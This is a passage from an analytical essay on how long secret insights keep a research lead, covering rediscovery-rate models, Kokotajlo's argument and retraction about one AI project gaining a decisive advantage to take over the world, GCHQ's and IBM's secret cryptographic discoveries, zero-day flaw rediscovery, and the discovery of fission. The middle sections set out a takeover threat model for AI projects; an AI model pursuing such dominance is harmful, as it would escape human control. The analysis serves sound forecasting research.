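Clancy gives two reasons to distrust the extrapolation. The risk could rise over time as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge and the missing idea becomes easier to see, or fall as people stop thinking about the problem. He also applies the same risk to all ideas, although important ones probably attract more researchers. If the risk for an important idea were 10% a year, an assumed figure, the chance of it staying undiscovered for twenty years would drop to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas but not in the details.

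Assuming that all insights are equally easy to find can produce very large errors. Suppose that one insight in ten is obvious, with λ = 1, and the other nine are obscure, with λ = 0.01. Rivals would find about 7% of the insights in the first year, 74% would remain unfound after twenty years, and the average wait would be 90 years. Someone who put the 7% into the formula would instead expect 22% to remain unfound after twenty years and calculate an average wait of 13 years. The early finds come almost entirely from the obvious insights, so they are weak evidence about the rest. A laboratory could not tell from the 7% whether it had an obvious insight, which it would keep to itself for a year on average, or an obscure one, which it would keep for a century.

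### Biases in the measured rates

Publication stops some rivals before they finish, so fewer duplicates occur than would under secrecy. A fair estimate of λ is therefore the number of duplicates divided by the time during which they could still occur.

The protein data show how much this matters. Two teams found roughly 3% of the structures, and the second team had to finish within the archive's confidential period of two to six months. A 3% chance over four months corresponds to a λ of about 0.09 per year and an average wait of 11 years. Treating the same 3% as a yearly chance would give 33 years. Even the 11-year figure assumes a constant rate, and the rate probably falls over time. A team that finishes a few months after the winner must have been well advanced when the winner finished, and once such teams are done, only searchers who have barely begun remain.

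Lists of multiples have the opposite fault and make lags look too short. Suppose that news of every discovery reaches all rivals after one year and stops them, so that a list can include only duplicates completed within that year. The listed lags will then average about six months whether the true average wait is 40 years or 9.5 years, and about five months if it is one year. The list gets longer as rivals get faster, but the lags on it hardly change. The typical gap of months between rival discoverers in a catalogue therefore mostly reflects how quickly news travelled. The catalogues do include some long lags, such as those between Cavendish and the scientists who repeated his work, but his were possible only because he had left so much unpublished.

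A third problem is that most of the measured rates are for average projects, whereas a leading laboratory's rivals may all be working on the same few problems. If searchers work independently, their rates add up. A problem with fifty times the usual number of equally good searchers would have fifty times the usual λ, cutting a 40-year wait to less than ten months. Differences of about this size occur in structural biology. But more searchers shorten the lead only if they are looking for the insight that the leader has. A laboratory could work on the most popular problem in its field and still solve it in a way that nobody else was considering.

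The hidden duplicates and the low rates for average projects both suggest that leads are shorter than the table's first row implies, but the short lags in the lists make leads look shorter than they are. Nobody has measured any of these three effects well enough to correct for it, so 2.5% is at best a starting point for a secret that several well-funded rivals are trying to find.

### When a secret insight stops being a lead

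"How long will the lead last?" can mean several things, and the answers differ by more than a factor of ten even when λ is the same. The calculations below illustrate this with λ = 0.5 and are not estimates for any real laboratory. Suppose a leader has four rivals, each of which finds any given insight at this rate and learns nothing from the leader or the other rivals.

The leader stops being the only group with a particular insight when any of its four rivals finds it. The chance that one rival still lacks it after t years is e^(−0.5t), so the chance that all four lack it is the fourth power of that, or e^(−2t). The combined rate is 2 a year, and the average wait is six months.

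A given rival, chosen in advance, takes two years on average to match the leader. This is the relevant figure if the leader worries about one competitor in particular. A record of quick duplications can make that competitor seem closer than it is, because the first of the rivals to match the leader takes only six months on average.

Now suppose that the leader's advantage consists of ten insights, all of which are necessary, and that a given rival is looking for all ten in parallel. While ten are missing, the rival finds them at a combined rate of 10λ, so the first takes 1/(10λ) years, or about ten weeks. Nine are then missing and the next takes 1/(9λ). The total is

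(1/λ) × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 2 × 2.93 = 5.9 years.

The rival has half of the insights after about 16 months, but once it has nine, the last takes another two years on average. The rival has only about a 1% chance of finding all ten within two years. If it had to find them in order, because each insight made sense only after the one before it, finding all ten would take twenty years on average.

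These figures depend on assumptions that would not hold for real rivals. In the model, a rival has enough staff to look for ten things at once without slowing down, and finding one insight does not help it find the next. The model also treats each rival's success as independent of the others', but rivals with shared foundations would probably succeed or fail together more often. A newly published tool might help all four, and all four might share the same mistaken belief. This correlation would lengthen the six months, because four rivals who think alike cover less ground than four who do not. But the 5.9 years would shrink if the ten insights became findable together for similar reasons.

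Cooperation among the rivals would make an even bigger difference. If the four told each other everything, the group would find each insight at a rate of 2 a year and have all ten in about 18 months on average. A rival working alone would take four times as long.

### A leader that keeps discovering

So far the leader has discovered nothing new while its rivals catch up. Suppose instead that it finds new insights at a rate of r per year and keeps them all secret. Let N be the number that it has and a given rival lacks. Each year r new ones join this stock, and the rival finds about λN of those already in it. The stock stops growing when the two flows are equal, which happens when

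N = r/λ.

With r = 5 and λ = 0.5, the leader has ten exclusive insights on average, although the rival matches each one after an average of two years. Similarly, if five customers an hour enter a shop and each stays two hours, there are usually about ten people inside. A leader that starts with no exclusive insights has about four after one year and nine after five.

A lead can therefore persist even though each insight behind it is soon matched. This is a serious problem for the argument that leads based on insight are short. Evidence that rivals match discoveries within months would show that λ is high, but not how large r is. The number of exclusive insights in this model varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution. With an average of ten, the chance that the leader has none at a given moment is about one in 20,000. If the leader found only one new insight a year,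 the average would be two, and the leader would have none about 14% of the time.

The rival also makes discoveries, and the leader lacks some of them. If the rival finds s new insights a year and the leader matches these at the same rate λ, the rival's own stock is s/λ and the leader's net advantage is

(r − s)/λ.

If the rival finds four insights a year, the leader's net advantage is (5 − 4)/0.5 = 2. The leader has ten insights that the rival lacks, and the rival has eight that the leader lacks. Counting only the leader's secrets would overstate its advantage fivefold. If the leader is also better at matching the rival's discoveries, say at a rate of 1 a year instead of 0.5, the rival has only four insights that the leader lacks, and the net advantage rises to six.

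Two equally good groups would each have ten exclusive insights and no net advantage on average. At any time, though, luck alone would typically put one ahead by four or five. That lead would last for a while and then disappear or reverse, even if neither group changed.

Subtracting one stock from the other also assumes that insights are interchangeable, but a rival's eight minor improvements do not make up for a major one it lacks.

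### Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) used a similar model to argue that one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. He was answering people who expected a soft takeoff, in which many projects advance together and AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but ten to a hundred times faster. They thought no project could get that far ahead, because none would innovate faster than everyone else combined.

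Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't have to. In his model, each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use all the public ones plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use the most innovations, even if its rivals together produce far more. If it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second-best project does, the gap between them keeps growing.

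He then estimated how large a gap would be enough. He thought that a power thirty years ahead of the world during the industrial era could have conquered it, citing how quickly naval fleets became obsolete and the havoc that the Germany of 1939 could have caused in 1910. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He considered such leads plausible because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, and because investors or a parent company could support a project for years without sales. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He estimated a probability of 30% or more that a soft takeoff would give a single project the ability to take over.

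Some of his arithmetic overstated the lead. In his example, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At ten to a hundred times the speed, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the thirty years he thought necessary.

The 2019 model also left out independent discovery. Kokotajlo listed leaks, spies and sales as the ways a hoarded innovation could get out, but a rival can also find the innovation for itself. If the leader hoards five new insights a year and its rival four, and neither ever finds the other's, the leader's net advantage grows by one insight every year without limit. With rediscovery at λ = 0.5, the advantage levels off at two insights. For it to keep growing, the leader's rate of discovery would have to keep rising relative to its rival's, or λ would have to keep falling.

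### Kokotajlo's retraction

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument for a different reason. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time, which is how long a rival would take to reach the leader's current number of ideas. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

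Kokotajlo began with the case in which every project keeps all its ideas to itself and progresses in proportion to the number it has. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader starts with 200 and the follower with 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. He compared this with two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

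Most projects do not hoard everything, so Kokotajlo next supposed that the leader makes only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public discoveries. In the comparison with cars, most of the acceleration now comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. For example, if the leader has 100 ideas and the follower 90, and each gains ten a year, the follower is one year behind. If progress then becomes ten times faster, both receive 90 public ideas over the next year, while the leader makes ten of its own and the follower nine. The leader ends the year with 200 ideas and the follower with 189. The gap has grown from ten ideas to eleven, but the follower now gains 99 ideas a year, so it needs only about 40 days to reach the leader's present total.

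Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still thought one project could get a decisive advantage, for instance if a single company did 30% of the important research at the start. But he told a commenter who wanted to keep the original essay that its main argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

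The retraction's arithmetic is right, but the time a follower takes to match the leader's total number of ideas shows only how quickly it reaches a similar general level, not how long any one secret lasts. After 40 days the follower has as many ideas as the leader had, but not the same ones. If the leader's advantage depends on one particular secret, the follower could read thousands of public papers and still lack it.

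### Objections and replies

One commenter on the retraction asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He admitted that his model was makeshift, because it based the advantage on clock time and then assumed that the time required would shrink as progress accelerated. He thought a better model might use the lead in ideas directly. He said it would support this model if the lead needed for domination, measured in years, had shrunk in proportion to the rise in ideas produced per year, but he had no data on this.

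The answer matters for a leader that keeps discovering. Suppose that everyone's research becomes ten times faster, so that r rises from 5 to 50 and λ from 0.5 to 5. The leader still has r/λ = 10 exclusive insights, but each now lasts an average of ten weeks instead of two years. This does the leader no harm if ten exclusive insights are enough to win a war or a market. But if the leader must first spend a year building something with them, its rivals will have most of them before it finishes. Faster research therefore hurts leaders whose insights take a long time to apply, and Kokotajlo's measure in clock time suits those leaders better.

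A lead that stays the same length in time can also become more valuable. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, the leader pulls further away. For example, when output doubles every year, a country one year ahead is twice as large as its follower. When output doubles every three months, the same one-year lead makes it sixteen times as large. This favours the leader only if its lead in time survives the acceleration, and Kokotajlo's retraction gives reason to doubt that it would.

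A project that hoards its innovations also forgoes the income from selling them, which could let competitors that do sell outgrow it. Kokotajlo lists this among the factors that might shorten a lead. Rivals might also pool their research. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought this would be hard because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, and he added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which could then gain the advantage. Pooling would still end the original leader's advantage much sooner, as the difference between 18 months and 5.9 years in the earlier example suggests.

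Another commenter objected that ideas within a field get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that each capability has its own supply of easy ideas. Projects that start in different places would then specialise, and one might gain an overwhelming lead in a single capability while lagging in others. Kokotajlo accepted that ideas get harder to find but doubted that this contradicted his model. The objection does make a single value of λ less realistic. A leader that has used up the easy ideas may find new ideas more slowly, which lowers r, but its rivals will also take longer to match them, which lowers λ. If both fall by the same proportion, the leader's stock of secrets stays the same and each secret lasts longer.

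Commenters also disagreed about whether catching up would accelerate as much as discovery. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo still defended his 2019 claim about leaks. He argued that engineers who take apart a foreign product work at human speed, so copying it would take about as long as before even if its makers were inventing a hundred times faster. Davidson replied that copying should, if anything, be easier to speed up than inventing, because a copier starts with clues. They were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo assumed that the leader had highly capable AI and its rivals had only human engineers, and he agreed that copying would also be nearly a hundred times faster if both sides had similar AI.

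Copying a product is leakage, but the same distinction applies when rivals find an insight independently. If only the leader's research becomes a hundred times faster, r rises a hundredfold while λ stays the same, so the leader has a hundred times as many exclusive insights. If the rivals' research speeds up by the same factor, the number of exclusive insights stays the same, but each lasts a hundredth as long.

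## Secret discoveries in cryptography and their public rediscovery

Secret work is better than published science for measuring λ, because no publication stops rivals before they make the discovery themselves, so the full lag can be observed. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. Government cryptographers write dated reports for one another, and since the 1970s university and company researchers have worked openly on the same problems. When an agency releases its old reports, anyone can compare their dates with those of the public discoveries.

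Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that agencies normally reveal secret cryptographic work only when they can gain nothing more from keeping it secret. In practice, that is often after outsiders have found the same thing, so a discovery from 1970 that no outsider has repeated is probably still secret. The lags that historians can see are therefore likely to be shorter than those of secret discoveries in general.

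### The secret work at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a secret number or setting that controls how a cipher scrambles a text. Somebody had to carry the key from one to the other, which was tolerable for an embassy but not for a large network. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) points out that a network of a thousand people needs about half a million keys for every pair to have its own.

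James Ellis worked at CESG, the branch of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected government communications. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage their keys, but everyone, Ellis included, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody looked for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report of October 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he had made it himself. The recipient had this advantage because he took part in the encryption, so the caller didn't need to know anything secret.

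In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary written messages, and within a few minutes he proved that it could. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his report of January 1970, describes three enormous imaginary look-up tables, all of which the enemy may have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender uses x and the message to find an entry z in the second table, and sends back z. The recipient then uses z and k to look up the message in the third table. An eavesdropper has x and z but not k, and because the entries are in random order, he would have to search a whole column of the second table. For a message of 100 bits (binary digits), a column has 2^100 entries.

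Nobody could build such tables, since the second would need 2^200 entries. Ellis had shown only that what he called non-secret encryption was logically possible. He reported that attempts to find a practical version had failed, though they had at times seemed "tantalisingly near to success".

Clifford Cocks found one almost four years later. His method relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Cocks (1973) set it out in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November. The recipient chooses two primes and sends only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so N is 35, and the message is 3. Dividing 3^35 by 35 leaves 12, so the sender transmits 12. From the two primes, the recipient can calculate the powers that undo the encryption.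 12^5 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 12^3 leaves 3 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both is 3, the original message. Although 35 is easy to factor, no one knew a practical way to factor the product of two primes that were each, say, a hundred digits long.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, soon found a different method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes a scheme in which the sender raises the message to a secret power and transmits the result. The recipient raises that to a secret power of his own and sends it back. The sender undoes the first power and returns the result to the recipient, who undoes the second and reads the message. It is like sending a box back and forth, with each person adding a padlock and later removing it, so that the box is never unlocked in transit. The method works because the powers, like the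 padlocks, can be removed in either order. Its drawback is that each message takes three transmissions.

### The public work in California and Massachusetts

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle proposed a term paper for a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley. His topic was secure communication over insecure channels, the problem Ellis had worked on. The lecturer, Lance Hoffman, couldn't understand the proposal and made him rewrite it. After this happened again, Merkle dropped the course but kept working on the idea.

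In Merkle's method, one person sends a million puzzles, each hiding a different key, and the other picks one at random and solves it by brute force. The second person then encrypts a standard test message with that key, so that the first can work out which key it was. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle to solve and must solve half a million on average. Diffie estimates that, with plausible equipment, sending the puzzles, solving one and identifying the key would take about a minute each, and that an eavesdropper with similar equipment would need about a year. That is a small margin by cryptographers' standards, but unlike Ellis's tables, Merkle's system could be built.

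Whitfield Diffie, who was working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, reached the same general idea by another route in May 1975. He wanted to solve the problems of key distribution and digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic message. He saw that a function could solve both if it was easy to compute but only someone with secret information could reverse it. Anybody could then encrypt a message with a public key, and only the holder of the matching secret key could read it. Diffie did not yet have such a function.

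Diffie and Hellman wrote up the idea in December 1975 and sent copies around. Merkle got one through another Berkeley student and wrote to them. He had been working only on key distribution, and Diffie and Hellman realised that this might be easier than the combined problem. Early one morning in May 1976, Hellman found an elegant solution to key distribution. He and Diffie described it in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), which the journal received on 3 June and published in November.

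Small numbers can show how the exchange works. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a base, 3, and a prime, 17. Alice chooses a secret number, 6, divides 3^6 by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15. Bob chooses 7, divides 3^7 by 17 and sends Alice the remainder, 11. Alice then raises 11 to the power 6, divides by 17 and gets a remainder of 8. Bob does the same with 15 to the power 7 and also gets 8, because both have in effect calculated 3^(6×7). They can use 8 as a key, although neither of them sent it. An eavesdropper sees 3, 17, 15 and 11. To get the key, she apparently has to work out which power of 3 leaves 15, or which leaves 11. She can try every possibility when the prime is only 17. If it has 200 bits, however, Alice and Bob need at most 400 multiplications for each step, while the best method Diffie and Hellman knew for the eavesdropper took about 10^30 operations.

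Their paper left open how to build the full system with public and secret keys. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) solved this with the RSA algorithm, which they described in a memorandum dated 4 April 1977. RSA is nearly the same as Cocks's method. Cocks always used N as the encrypting power, whereas RSA lets the recipient choose it. Ellis calls the differences superficial.

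### The lead on each idea

Later accounts disagree about who did what at GCHQ. *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a web page by the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, credits Ellis with the factoring scheme, although Cocks wrote the note describing it and Ellis himself credits Cocks. The dates below come from the original reports and from Ellis's and Diffie's histories.

| Idea | GCHQ | Public researchers | GCHQ's lead |
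|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 (Merkle), May 1975 (Diffie) | Nearly 5 years over Merkle, 5 years 4 months over Diffie |
| Encryption based on factoring | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | After January 1974, written up on 10 August 1976 | May 1976 | At most 2 years 4 months, possibly none |

The lead on key exchange is the hardest to establish. Many accounts say that Williamson discovered it in 1974, but his note of that January contains only the method with three transmissions. The version that Diffie and Hellman published does not appear until *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), dated 10 August, nearly ten weeks after the journal received their manuscript. Judged only by dated documents, the public researchers were first.

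Williamson very probably had the idea before he wrote it down. He called his note "much-delayed" and said this was partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. Ellis recalls that Williamson wrote up the exchange much later than he thought of it, and that he himself had described it to colleagues on several occasions. But Ellis gives no date, and GCHQ was reading Diffie and Hellman's work by July 1976, so their progress may have prompted Williamson to write up his idea. The lead could have been anywhere from zero to 28 months.

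GCHQ's lead shrank from one idea to the next because public researchers moved faster once they had started. They took 23 months to get from Diffie's idea to RSA, while GCHQ had taken 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme.

The NSA might have discovered the concept before GCHQ did. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* presents a Kennedy administration memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons in NATO as evidence that the NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before 1976. The evidence is indirect at best, but if the claim were right, the lag between secret and public discovery of the concept would have been more than ten years, about twice as long as the GCHQ reports suggest.

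### Cocks's half hour

Cocks had joined GCHQ only that September, with a background in number theory. A colleague described Ellis's problem to him, and he later recalled solving it in about half an hour. The problem had been open at GCHQ since January 1970. Singh writes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that no one there, including Ellis, could supply the mathematics, and Ellis said his own number theory was too weak.

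Cocks had the advantage of a well-posed problem. Ellis had shown that a solution could exist and worked out what properties it must have. He had even suggested in his report looking for a process that could be reversed only by someone who knew the input to another function, one that was hard to invert. In Cocks's scheme the primes are that input and multiplication is the function. Once a number theorist heard the question put this way, factoring was a natural thing to try. Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, independently suggested multiplying primes to Diffie as an example of a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse.

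Neither half an hour nor 46 months is a good measure of how hard the problem was. Most of the delay occurred because few people knew of the problem, and apparently none of them had the right training until Cocks arrived. Secrecy slowed GCHQ's own research because Ellis could consult only colleagues with clearance, while a public paper would have reached hundreds of number theorists.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman also started with a problem someone else had posed. Rivest told Communications of the ACM that Diffie and Hellman's paper had stimulated their work. They took months rather than half an hour, partly because they also wanted the system to provide signatures, but they had a solution within about five months of the paper's publication in November 1976. A laboratory that hides its method but reveals the problem it has solved may therefore give away much of its lead. GCHQ had kept both secret,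 and outsiders took longer to find the problem than to solve it.

### How independent the public researchers were

The public discoveries appear to have been independent of GCHQ's. The NSA has acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had no access to classified material, and Diffie traces his ideas to other sources. One was a 1950s method for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, in which a radar sends a random challenge and the aircraft must encrypt it correctly. Another was a way to check computer passwords without storing them, which came from Roger Needham at Cambridge. John Gill, a colleague at Stanford, suggested the calculation with powers and remainders that Hellman later used for the exchange.

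The secret and public groups shared foundations. Williamson's note of 1976 and *New Directions in Cryptography* both cite the second volume of Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*. The number theory that Cocks and RSA both needed was about two centuries old. By the 1970s, however, computers had become cheap enough to calculate with very large numbers, and there were computer networks to protect.

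The public researchers were much less independent of one another. Diffie and Merkle came up with the concept of public-key cryptography separately, about six to eight months apart, but Hellman found the key exchange after reading Merkle, and the MIT group started from Diffie and Hellman's paper. So the three rows of the table are not three separate tests of how long a secret lasts. If Diffie and Merkle had both chosen other careers, GCHQ might have kept all three ideas to itself for years longer.

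Hardly anyone outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, so we can infer little from GCHQ's five-year lead about how long a lead would last in a field with thousands of researchers.

### Why GCHQ gained little from being first

GCHQ was slow to exploit its discovery. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key by his faster method. He thought the technology of the day would allow a working system with special hardware, but he could not prove that any version was secure, a serious objection when the users are armed forces. By the time computers were fast enough to make the idea attractive, it was public knowledge.

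The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. He writes that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, and that digital signatures didn't occur to them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's 1970 report, which begins with the burden of sending secret information in parallel with the messages and names remote key setting as a "very profitable use". The second claim looks right, since none of the GCHQ notes from 1970 to 1976 proposes signatures. An army with a chain of command and trusted couriers had less need for them than a bank dealing with strangers.

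Outsiders therefore had a valuable idea that the leader lacked, and another that proved less valuable. In 1976 Merkle began to build an encryption system on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis admits that nobody in the closed community had anticipated this. The community lost little by missing it, because Shamir showed in 1982 how to break the system. Cocks (2008) used the system in a lecture to illustrate that a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure cipher.

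GCHQ also misjudged how close its rivals were. In a classified paper from July 1976, Ellis discussed Diffie and Hellman's first publication and thought that they had little idea how to find a matching pair of public and secret keys, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. Bomgardner calls this a mistake, but Ellis was right about that problem, which *New Directions in Cryptography* itself described as largely open. However, he apparently didn't know that Diffie and Hellman had found the key exchange in May and no longer needed such a pair to distribute keys.

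By 15 October 1976, an NSA official had written a memorandum concluding that non-secret encryption was no longer secret. In 1979, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned that "the technical advantage which we now enjoy will certainly be eroded" as outsiders discovered and spread more ideas.

Even so, GCHQ kept its own role secret for another two decades. In 1982 Diffie, who had apparently heard something, took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked him how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. Ellis died on 25 November 1997, and his history of the work appeared on the CESG website a few weeks later. By 16 December, Blaze (1997) was recommending it to a mailing list in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel.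 Because GCHQ's work was still secret in 1990, anyone cataloguing multiple discoveries that year would have listed RSA as a single discovery.

### Differential cryptanalysis

A secret from the same decade lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that the American government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. By 1974 its designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, as it is now called, a powerful way to attack ciphers of this type. They built DES to resist the attack but did not disclose it publicly. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented the same method at a conference in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM's discovery. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed the earlier discovery in a 1994 article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*.

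The method compares pairs of messages. One step in such a cipher combines the text with the key by flipping each bit of the text where the key has a 1. For example, the texts 1100 and 1010 differ in the two middle bits. The key 0101 turns them into 1001 and 1111, which still differ in the two middle bits. This happens with any key, because the key flips the same bits in both texts, so an analyst can follow the difference through this step without knowing the key. Other steps, which replace groups of bits according to fixed tables, change the difference, but they produce some new differences more often than others. If the analyst can have many pairs encrypted, they can use these slight biases to work out which guesses about the key are more likely.

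Biham and Shamir found that differential cryptanalysis easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it well. The attack they published on full DES in 1992 required encrypting about 140 trillion chosen messages. They also found that small changes to the tables in DES made it much weaker, so its designers probably knew about the method.

The lag was longer partly because hardly anyone outside governments and IBM was trying to break modern ciphers in the 1970s. The annual CRYPTO conferences began only in 1981. Many of those who entered the field chose public-key cryptography, which was new and had obvious uses. By the late 1980s there were many more researchers, and they had weaker ciphers to practise on, such as the Japanese FEAL.

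Numbers are only part of the explanation, because some very capable people did look. In 1976 Hellman, Merkle and Diffie, who had just reinvented much of public-key cryptography, examined DES with several colleagues and noticed unexplained structure in its tables. They suspected that someone might have planted a weakness, but they did not find the attack that the structure was there to prevent. They had no equivalent of Ellis's report from which to learn what kind of attack to look for.

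According to Coppersmith, IBM and the NSA also agreed not to publish the design criteria for DES, because these would have revealed the attack and lost the United States an advantage it had over other countries in cryptography. Outsiders could study every table in the finished cipher for about fifteen years, but they did not know what the tables were for. Rivals who can take a product apart may therefore still miss the insight behind it.

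The secret was more useful to its holders than GCHQ's had been. It had helped IBM make a stronger cipher, and it would have helped the NSA attack foreign ciphers whose designers did not know of it, though no public record shows how often the agency did so. The journalist Steven Levy reports in *Crypto* (2001) that the NSA already knew the method when IBM came across it. If so, two groups working in secret had found it by 1974, while researchers working in the open did not find it until 1990.

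### How often others find the same software flaw

Two famous cases are too few to estimate how often secret discoveries are rediscovered, but software flaws are numerous enough. Intelligence agencies and private companies search for flaws unknown to the software's makers, and some keep them secret so that they can break into computers. A government that holds such a flaw has to weigh its usefulness against the danger that a criminal or a foreign state will find it too, so it needs to know the rediscovery rate.

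Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained rare data on the rediscovery of secret software flaws for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). A private group gave them information on more than 200 flaws that it had secretly exploited between 2002 and 2016, and they checked when outsiders had made each one public. They estimated that in a typical year outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile. If that rate stayed constant, outsiders would take an average of 17 years to disclose a flaw.

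In the same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android operating system, and looked for records of the same flaw being reported by more than one person. They concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent finders within a year. At a constant rate, the average wait for a second finder would be between four and a half and six years. For Android alone, they found that the proportion reached about 14% within 60 days.

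The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. At a constant rate, that average would mean outsiders find about 13% of flaws a year, which is close to the lower of Herr and colleagues' figures, rather than 5.7%. The rate evidently varies between flaws. In the RAND data, a quarter became public within about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and a quarter had become public within 18 months, only a quarter would have remained secret after a little over seven years.

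Part of the remaining disagreement is about which flaws to count. The RAND data cover flaws that specialists had turned into working tools, and these specialists have good reason to prefer flaws that others are likely to miss. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to the makers of popular products, often for a reward. Many researchers examine the same new code with similar tools, so they often find the same flaws. A critic can fairly object that an intelligence agency would not hoard these flaws. Herr and colleagues can reply that the RAND figure leaves out any rival who finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

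Their own figure also misses some rivals, because a software maker normally fixes a flaw once someone has reported it, which ends the search as publication does in science. Both estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the flaws they cover. They also describe the chance that anyone, rather than one particular adversary, finds the flaw. Both datasets end in 2016, so neither reflects the AI systems that researchers now use to search code, which could raise the rate for everyone who has them.

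## Parallel work on nuclear fission and the hydrogen bomb

Few people outside governments worked on cryptography when GCHQ made its secret discoveries, but in 1939 nuclear physicists in Germany, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all studying uranium. They published their results freely at first, then gradually stopped because of the war. Historians have dated most of the important steps in each country, so we can compare how soon rivals matched different insights within one field.

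When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. This splitting, called fission, releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction. It also releases two or three new neutrons. If, on average, at least one of these splits another nucleus, the process continues as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction steady, while in a bomb it grows extremely fast.

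### The discovery of fission

Physicists produced fission in their laboratories for more than four years before they recognised it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and produced several new radioactive substances, which they took for elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), researchers, with groups in Berlin and Paris in the lead, spent the next few years trying to identify as many as sixteen of these substances and assigned ten of them to elements beyond uranium.

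In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that one of the supposed heavy elements was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus must have split, and on 13 January 1939 Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen. He had already told Niels Bohr, who exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" and sailed for the United States with the news. Physicists at Columbia University confirmed fission on 25 January. Bohr and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington the next day, and laboratories in Washington, Baltimore and Berkeley soon confirmed it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie detected the fragments in Paris at about the same time, according to AIP's *Nuclear Fission*.

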